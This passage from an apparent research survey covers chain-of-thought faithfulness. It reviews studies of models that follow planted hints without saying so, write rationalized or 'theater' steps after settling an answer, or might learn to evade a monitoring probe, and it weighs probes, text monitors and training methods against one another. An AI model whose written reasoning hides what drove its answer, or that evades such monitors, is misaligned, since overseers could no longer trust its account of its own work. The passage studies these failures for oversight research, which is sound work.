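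The bias does not always fix the answer in advance. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 99% of 200 replies and to the second in 63%, so about a third of its replies to the second question went against the bias. The low rates for reasoning models also do not rule out rationalization, because the test detects it only where it leads to a contradiction. A model that settles both answers early, gets both right and writes a consistent justification for each will pass.

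### Probes for motivated reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined hints with probes. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, first without a hint and then once with a hint for each option. One type of hint cited an expert. Another put the option in a metadata tag. For the third, the prompt contained an earlier reply, supposedly from the model, that had already chosen the option. Comparing the two answers gives a label:

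| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Another option | The hinted option | Motivated |
| Another option | The same as before | Resistant |
| The hinted option | The hinted option | Aligned |

A model could switch to the hinted option just because the prompt had changed. If that happened often, the model should also have switched often to options the hint did not favour, but those switches were uncommon.

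For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped replies that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained one nonlinear probe on the hidden states just before the reasoning and another on those at its end. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and had it estimate whether the hint had changed the answer.

The first comparison was between motivated and aligned replies, both of which end in the hinted option. The early probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, even without access to any of the reasoning. The later probe did clearly better than GPT-5-nano on Qwen and Gemma, and slightly better on Llama. In a harder test, the early probe had to separate motivated replies from both other kinds, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. If the groups are equal in size and the earlier bell-curve assumption holds, about 61–74% of its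 predictions would be correct.

It is less clear what the probes detect. A reply is defined as motivated if the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint, and as aligned if it would have chosen the same one. A probe can therefore separate the two by detecting whether the hint matches the answer the model would have chosen without it. That requires the model to have an early answer, but not a plan to justify the hint.

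Even knowing the correct answers would help a great deal. Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint and follows hints for every other option equally often. In aligned replies, the hinted option is then wrong 30% of the time. In motivated replies, it is wrong whenever the model's own answer was right, and two thirds of the time otherwise, which makes 90%. A predictor that calls a reply motivated whenever the hint is wrong has an AUC of

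$$\frac{0.90 + 0.70}{2} = 0.80$$

without using the hidden states or the reasoning. GPT-5-nano is a small model and had no training on these labels, so a stronger reader might also narrow the gap with the later probe.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were more than 86% accurate on Qwen and Gemma, even when the text never mentioned the hint. They also worked on replies that rejected the hint, so finding this information in the activations does not show that the model used it.

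The earlier reply changed the answer more often than any other hint. The prompt followed it with a request to explain the reasoning, so a model that defends the earlier answer is partly doing what the user asked. The keyword filter did not apply to these responses, so some may openly refer to the earlier answer, and calling those rationalizations would be wrong.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

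Researchers can also find out what produced an answer by tracing the computation inside a single reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Cox and colleagues cite a case from that work where the model derived its answer directly from the prompt rather than from the intermediate reasoning.

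A model could also invent reasoning to reach an answer suggested in the prompt. Suppose a user asks for five times some hard-to-compute quantity and suggests that the result is 4. The model could divide 4 by 5, write 0.8 as though it had computed the quantity, and then correctly conclude that 5 × 0.8 = 4. Every later step would follow from the written 0.8, so altering that number in a test would show that the answer depends on it. But the written reasoning would misrepresent where 0.8 came from. Tracing the model's computation could reveal that it derived 0.8 from the suggested answer. A simpler test would be to change the suggestion to 3 and see whether the model writes 0.6 instead.

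### Reasoning that the answer needs

This kind of fabrication is harder when nobody has given the model an answer and it cannot reach one in a single pass. In the arithmetic problems that Kudo and colleagues studied, the model used the written result of one step to calculate the next, so writing a false intermediate value would probably have made its final answer wrong.

Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful when it is not post-hoc. They tested two of the ways that remain. A model might use the extra tokens for unwritten computation, but replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy. It could also encode hidden information in its wording, but paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same.

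How much the answer depends on the written reasoning varies with the task. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) measured how far the reasoning mediates the answer. In pilot tests, the score was close to 0 for many question-answering items and reached 0.56 for some logic problems. The influence of hints varies in a similar way. Mirtaheri and Belkin's models followed hints least often on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and more often on common-sense questions. AQuA is also where Lanham and colleagues had found that answers depended most on the written reasoning.

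Written reasoning can mislead readers about its premises even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments, models sometimes cited different release dates for the same film depending on how the question was phrased. The models may have compared the films using the dates they wrote, while an unstated bias determined which dates those were. The confabulations that Cox and colleagues produced by steering may have arisen in the same way.

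The protection may also weaken as models improve, because a more capable model can solve harder problems without writing out the steps. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks tested, and that models' reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems.

### Training the text to match internal evidence

If probes can detect when the text and the computation disagree, researchers can train a model to reduce the disagreement. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For each task they chose one strategy, such as relying on a hint. They gave each reply two labels, one for whether the text states that strategy and one for whether a probe detects it in the hidden states. Their agreement score is the average of two F1 scores, one for replies where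 the strategy is present and one for replies where it is absent. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

In the hint task, the probe detects whether the hint noticeably raised the probability of the hinted answer. In the multiplication task, the model multiplies two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. Hong and colleagues trained the probe for this task on a substitution test, in which they altered a written partial product and checked whether the sum changed to match. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of replies in each category before training.

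| Task and model | Used and stated | Used, not stated | Stated, not used | Neither | Agreement before | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 27.0 | 4.6 | 57.6 | 0.595 | 0.689 |
| Hint, Qwen3-8B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| Hint, Gemma 2 9B | 9.0 | 29.9 | 2.0 | 59.1 | 0.574 | 0.729 |
| Multiplication, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 0.587 | 0.692 |
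| Multiplication, Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 0.590 | 0.678 |
| Multiplication, Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 0.759 | 0.870 |

When a hint influenced the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it only about a quarter of the time. Most of the acknowledgements in Qwen3-8B's reasoning referred to hints that, according to the probe, had not influenced its answer.

The multiplication replies in the "stated, not used" column come closest to meeting both conditions for rationalization. The text presents the answer as the sum of two partial products, but the answer does not depend on them. Hong and colleagues attribute these answers to direct recall. Some may have another cause, since a model that detected and corrected the altered number would also give an answer that doesn't follow from it.

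A third task used questions with two steps, such as naming the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. In 32–54% of replies, the text included the name of the intermediate person (Justin Bieber in this example), but the probe did not find that person in the hidden states. This probably overstates the disagreement, because the probe read only the tokens that name the starting person, and a model must have computed the intermediate name by the time it writes that name.

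Hong and colleagues compared three training methods. The simplest was to sample many replies, keep those in which the text and the probe agreed, and train the model on them. The other two used a reward that adds a bonus for agreement to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{accuracy}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[B_{\text{text}}(y) = B_{\text{probe}}(y)]$$

Here $y$ is a reply, the two $B$ values are the labels, and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the weight of the bonus. With the best method for each model and task, agreement rose by an average of 25.5% relative to its starting value. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on the hint and two-step tasks and rose on multiplication.

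Training can make a model's written reasoning agree better with its computation by changing either one. Hong and colleagues conclude that, on multiplication, training changed how the models reason. They took replies whose labels had moved towards faithfulness and altered the partial products again. This changed the output in 29.0% of cases before training and 72.0% afterwards. Selecting replies that had improved probably exaggerates the increase, but the full test set also showed an increase, though a smaller one.

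On the other two tasks, training mainly changed what the models report. Removing the hint changed the output about as often before training (59.5%) as after (62.7%). For Qwen3-8B, the largest shift was from acknowledging a hint that had no influence to not mentioning it, which happened in 8.2% of replies. That makes the text more accurate, but it is different from getting a model to disclose a hint it did follow.

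These results depend on the probes, which were 83–91% accurate on held-out examples. When a probe is wrong, the bonus rewards a model for a false account of its own computation. Hong and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with other methods, such as checking whether adding the hint changed the answer, and agreement still improved.

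## How the readable answer changes while the model reasons

A probe can predict most of a model's final answers from its early ones even when reasoning corrects many errors. For example, a model's early answers might be right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Its reasoning might then correct 12 of the 20 wrong answers and spoil 2 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, halving the errors, but the early answer would still match the final one on 86 questions. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, that match rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.94.

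On yes-or-no questions, every changed answer is either a correction or a new error. If reasoning corrects a share $c$ of the answers and spoils a share $s$, then

$$\text{gain} = c - s, \qquad \text{match} = 1 - (c + s), \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{gain} \le 1 - \text{match}$$

Gemma 2 9B just fits this limit on the sports questions. The probe's AUC of 0.956 implies that it misses about 11% of the final answers, and reasoning raised accuracy by 11.2 points over direct answers. Qwen 2.5 7B does not fit the limit on anachronisms, where reasoning raised accuracy by 11.8 points even though the probe's AUC was 1.000. Either the prompt that asks for reasoning had already led the model to a different early answer than the direct-answer prompt did, or the probe, which was trained on final answers, had learned to predict corrections. A single reading before the reasoning cannot distinguish these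 explanations, so researchers have to track the answer through the text to find where it changes.

### Three ways to follow an answer

Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways.

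Their attention probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Let the columns of $\mathbf{H}$ be those states at one layer. The probe computes a score for each option:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}_v \mathbf{H}\,\bigl[\text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}_q \mathbf{H})\bigr]^{\top}$$

$\mathbf{W}_q$ gives every token a relevance score, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. $\mathbf{W}_v$ turns each token's state into four option scores, and the probe uses the weights to average those option scores across tokens. Training used random-length beginnings of the reasoning so that one probe would work at any point in it.

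The forced answer needs no training. The researchers insert text that closes the thinking section and opens the final answer, then read the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. The third method uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor. It reads the question and the reasoning so far and predicts which option the model will choose. The researchers instruct it not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text shows no clear leaning.

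The main comparison starts inside the thinking section, so even its first readings come after some reasoning tokens, whereas the states at the colon in Cox and colleagues' experiments come before any reasoning. But the appendix also reports the probes' accuracy over the prompt, and the better probes already beat the 28% chance level while the models were still processing the question.

### Why single-token probes failed

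A linear probe that read one token at a time averaged 31.9% accuracy across R1's MMLU responses, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model updates its current answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it in the state of every token. This would also fit the early drop in the tool-call probes.

An attention probe is more flexible, so it might compute some answers itself. As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. Neither this check nor the shuffled-answer control discussed earlier can rule that out.

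Comparing layers gives better evidence that the probe reads the model's answer rather than solving the question itself. In R1, the answer became readable rather suddenly at about layer 20. A probe that solved the questions from their wording should have done nearly as well on earlier layers, where the wording is just as available. In GPT-OSS, probes on the first few layers also had some success, so part of the score for that model may come from cues or from the probe's own computation.

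### Recall questions and harder science questions

On MMLU, the attention probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not predict the final answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative and the second genuine.

To compare them, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and measured how much the slopes differed, averaged over the reasoning:

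| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position runs from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, a value of 0.417 means the monitor's accuracy rose by roughly 42 percentage points more than the probe's. A value near 0 means the two rose by about the same amount, though one may still have been much more accurate than the other throughout.

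The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is very clear for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose value on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its value on MMLU. The measure also depends on where the text states its conclusion, so a model that honestly explains an answer it can recall at once will also show a large gap if it states the answer last.

Early exit is a more practical test of how much the later reasoning adds. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 80% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% confidence threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 40% of the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives 30% for GPQA-Diamond, and Goodfire's summary gives a maximum saving of 68%.) Changed answers still matter because a small loss of accuracy can be a large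 increase in errors. A model that originally scored 90% would make about three more errors per hundred questions, in addition to the original ten.

### Smaller models

A smaller model may have to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them to imitate its reasoning. Averaged over the whole response, probe accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

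This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning. But R1 also differs from the smaller models in its architecture, and it learned its reasoning by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Some of the smaller models' probes also trained unreliably. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed altogether at most layers, which may be due to how they were trained rather than to missing information.

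### When the text reconsiders

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". These phrases would be mere style if they appeared just as often when the model's answer was already settled. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of turning point in the text: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then selected the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 responses qualified.

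These confident responses had 0.020 turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. For reconsiderations alone, the rates were 0.015 and 0.033. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 turning points per step in confident responses and 0.096 in the others. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, since R1's rate in confident responses was still 44% of its rate in the others. Hard questions could also cause both the hesitant wording and the lower confidence, without either affecting the other.

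To test whether the text and the probe change at about the same time, Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points in the text within ten steps of a jump of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, which might suggest that the answer had changed before the text did, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the jumps, although reconsiderations on MMLU were also more common after a jump (59%) than without one (35%). The results changed substantially with different window lengths and thresholds, and they conclude that no simple local rule connects the text to the probe.

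When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe already favoured the eventual answer with over 90% confidence at the end of the prompt, and its confidence did not change as R1 reasoned.

In the other response, to the Python question described earlier, the text and the probe both switched to another answer at step 38. Before the switch, the probe's confidence in the first answer, which would be right in Python 2, had risen to 90%. So the model can still correct its answer after the probe reaches 90% confidence halfway through the reasoning. This is compatible with the probe being well calibrated, since a well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in ten at that level.

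### Where corrected answers settle

Scalena and colleagues studied only responses that reasoning had improved. They dropped every response where the model was already right when forced to answer without reasoning, and kept only those where the full reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. In the example of 100 questions, they would study the 12 corrections and ignore the 80 answers that were right from the start.

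The models were GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, and the problems came from mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence $i$, the researchers forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence the most:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For GPT-OSS on the mathematics set MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared in one step rather than gradually. When it appeared depended mostly on the model. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43–68%.

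Before the boundary, the models often favoured other answers. These "mid-guesses" had an average probability of 0.69, and responses that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). When GPT-OSS attempted the same problem several times, many of the mid-guesses recurred. Probing the model or forcing an answer at one of those points would have produced a confident answer that the model later abandoned.

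Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. In one condition, they cut the text off at the boundary and changed numbers before it. In the other, they kept the full text and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, text before boundary altered | Answer unchanged, text after boundary altered |
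|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because, with the rest of the reasoning removed, the model had no later text that might have helped it recover from the false numbers. When half the later numbers were false, the answer changed 28% of the time, so the later text still affects the answer, as Cox and colleagues' planted errors did.

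The researchers call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect on the answer. They add that the text may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions. The researchers force the model to answer, which pushes it to commit when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

A model can settle early on a wrong answer too. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. It scores the options at the start, after each quarter of the reasoning and at the end. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had the highest score by the midpoint and kept it until the end. The rest of the reasoning did not correct these mistakes, so stopping such a response early would save tokens without losing accuracy.

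### Corrupting one step at a time

The commitment boundary marks where the text becomes sufficient for the final answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured instead how much harm an error does at each step. They planted one error in a short chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's margin for the correct answer with its margin after the intact chain. The margin $\text{LD}$ is the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, scaled so that models are comparable:

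$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the error halves the margin, the result is 50. A negative result means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K arithmetic, the average score was above 96 for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B, so the models' answers depended strongly on the reasoning steps. On PrOntoQA, where a model applies a chain of made-up rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus", Gemma scored −52.5 while getting 99% of the answers right. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Gemma computes the answer in advance and the reasoning only disturbs it. The wording of the errors may also have contributed, because their sample error changes "every" to "no",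 which might push a model towards answering "False", and that answer is sometimes correct.

The paper's main claim is that reasoning stops mattering after a "horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, where an error does the most damage, but its results vary more than that. The most damaging error came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K and between steps 9 and 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. On PrOntoQA, it came at step 11 of 16 for Gemma and at the last step for the other two models, which leaves no steps after the horizon. Because the researchers delete everything after the error, a weak effect at a late step may also mean that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer.

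These peaks come later than most of the boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a worked arithmetic solution usually reaches its result in the last step or two, while a reasoning model may check its result several times after reaching it.

### Agreement between the text and the internal answer

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations step by step in nine models on seven sets of questions. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the hidden state. They counted the model as internally committed if this probability exceeded 0.3, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

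Agreement depended more on the questions than on the model. It reached 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA but was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. Reasoning training had no consistent effect on agreement. Compared with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, the models distilled from R1 had lower agreement at 32 billion parameters, higher agreement at 14 billion and about the same at 7 billion.

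Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of the detected mismatches were "confabulated steps", in which the internal measure hardly changes while the text continues. They interpret these steps as reasoning written after the model has committed to an answer. Cutting the text off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps barely affected accuracy, which suggests that much of it is unnecessary for the answer.

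It is less clear that the model had committed to an answer before the text revealed it. The two measures also disagree when the text has already stated the answer but the logit lens gives it a probability below 0.3. This could easily happen, because the state at the end of a step largely reflects the next words the model will write, which are often the start of another step. If the probability then stays low, the step would fit the description of a confabulated one. Li and colleagues say "premature convergence" occurs when the internal measure settles at least two steps before the text states the answer, and 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without it.

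Both measures also track the correct answer instead of the one the model gives, so a model firmly committed to a wrong answer would count as uncommitted. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the correct answer, the model's eventual answer and its current preference as the same thing.

The study appears to contradict Boppana and colleagues on one point. Across 35 combinations of model and question set, agreement was lower where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42), whereas Boppana and colleagues found that R1's text tracked its internal answer best on the harder questions. But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and it weakened to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used ranks instead of raw values. The methods also differ, since Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to gather information from the whole text, while the study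 used the logit lens to look for one word in one state.

### Instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models

A more direct way to find cases where the answer changes is to make the model answer before it reasons and compare that answer with its final one. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this for eight models on common-sense questions, law-school admission questions and other multiple-choice tasks, most of which benefit little from reasoning. On average, the answer changed in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for models distilled from R1.

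Reinforcement learning therefore did not make the final answer differ from the early one more often, at least for Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B on these tasks. When those two models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to change it from wrong to right. A model can thus reason better even if it changes few answers, as in the example of the 100 questions, where reasoning changed only 14 answers.

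Some of the answer changes counted in the distilled models' 65% may come from the forced-answer format and not from the reasoning. These models began with much less certainty about their answers, so many of their forced answers may have been little better than guesses. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes on the smaller distilled models predicted the final answer better than forced answers did, perhaps because the models' training never covered being stopped suddenly.

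Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It usually stayed flat in instruction-tuned models, except on difficult questions such as those in GPQA, and rose in distilled models, often sharply at the last step. In QwQ-32B, the probabilities changed during the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same, which is consistent with the model checking its answer and confirming it.

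They then added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. This is close to the test suggested earlier for whether a hint settles the answer at once or affects it through the written reasoning. In the reasoning models, the hinted option was usually probable before the reasoning began and remained so. If the written reasoning then doesn't mention the hint, it meets both conditions for a rationalization.

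In two of the distilled models, the hinted option often became probable only as the reasoning went on, even when the text never acknowledged the hint. In those cases, the reasoning was unfaithful but still helped produce the answer. Some of the reasoning models' responses credited the hint even though the text had hardly changed the answer's probability. A nearly constant probability therefore does not show that the text is misleading.

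### Training models to stop after committing

If the text after commitment adds nothing, training could discourage it. Parekh and Goyal propose a way to do this in *Drop the Act* (2026), called ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning). They first collect reasoning from a base model and force an answer after every step. They treat the first step at which the forced answer is correct as the commitment point and label every later step "theater". They then train an attention probe to recognise theater steps from the base model's hidden states, and freeze both the probe and a copy of the base model.

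During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight replies to each question. The frozen copy processes the same text, and the probe gives each reply $k$ an average theater score $\bar{p}^{(k)}$. A correct reply normally earns a reward $r^{(k)}$ of 1. ProFIL keeps the reward only if the score is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\tilde{r}^{(k)} = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p}^{(k)} < \tau]\; r^{(k)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(k)} = \mathbf{1}[\bar{p}^{(k)} < \tau]\; \frac{\tilde{r}^{(k)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

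Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight filtered rewards. The advantage $\hat{A}^{(k)}$ determines whether training makes a reply more or less likely.

Suppose four of the eight replies are correct and the probe flags two of them. The filtered rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The two concise correct replies get an advantage of about +1.7, and the four wrong ones get −0.6 if they pass the filter. The two flagged replies get 0, so training gives padded replies no credit but doesn't directly discourage them.

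Parekh and Goyal compared ProFIL with the same training without the filter, on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models distilled from R1. The share flagged is measured over replies, except on ToolUse, where it is measured over the planning blocks within them.

| Task | Flagged by the probe | Accuracy | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.6% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | −19% |
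| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | −4% |
| ToolUse (tool calls) | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | +5% |

The paper summarises this as a reduction of 11–100%, but the 100% on GSM8K represents three replies out of 500, and the 50% on MMLU represents four. The margins of error overlap on ToolUse, which had only 68 test cases. Most of the evidence comes from LiveCodeBench, where the number of flagged replies out of 131 fell from about 35 to 10.

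The model solved about four fewer LiveCodeBench problems in the final test. The paper's main results instead give the highest score reached on sampled replies during training, which rose from 30% to 37%. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the conclusion about accuracy depends on which score is used. They also ran each condition only once, so the gain on GSM8K may partly come from differences between training runs.

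A length penalty, by contrast, produced the shortest reasoning on LiveCodeBench but raised the share of flagged replies to 37.4%. The model apparently cut useful steps and kept some of the repetition.

The labels could discourage useful checking. A forced answer may be correct by luck, especially on a question with four options, and ProFIL's definition does not require it to stay correct. If a model's first answer is right, everything it writes afterwards counts as theater, including a serious check. Parekh and Goyal note that the method preserves self-correction, since a model that starts with a wrong answer does not reach the correct one until it fixes the error. But the model has to check its first answers to find the ones that need fixing. In the 100-question example, the 12 corrections depend on a habit of checking, and the filter would count that same checking as theater on the 80 answers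 that were right from the start.

A model might also learn to lower the probe's score while still writing reasoning it does not need. In ProFIL, the probe reads a frozen copy, so the model being trained cannot lower the score by changing its own activations, but it may still be able to do so by changing its text. Before the filter, 72% of the high-scoring programming replies restarted a finished solution under headings such as "Approach" or "Explanation". Afterwards, none of the replies did. The model may have stopped repeating itself, or it may have learned to repeat itself in a style that the probe does not recognise.

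Several checks favour the first explanation. When GPT-4.1 judged 100 programming replies from each model without seeing the probe's scores, the share it considered faithful rose from 49% to 73%. (The conference abstract of *Drop the Act* reports the same 24-point gain but names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.) A new probe trained on the updated model also detected less theater, down from 29.0% to 6.9%. But in side-by-side comparisons, a judge considered the unfiltered model's programming reply more padded in only 57% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

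Parekh and Goyal also relabelled programming replies using forced answers and found that the original probe separated the two kinds perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 before, during and after the model's training. The probe had scored only 0.928 on held-out data when they first trained it. The figures may differ because one covers whole replies and the other single steps, but the perfect score needs an explanation before it can count as proof that the model has not learned to evade the probe.

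The frozen copy also can't show whether the new model reaches answers sooner, which reinforcement learning may teach it to do, because it only shows when the base model would have had the answer. Reasoning that the base model needed could then become unnecessary without changing the probe's score. Researchers could detect this by collecting new forced answers from the updated model, but they would have to do so repeatedly throughout training.
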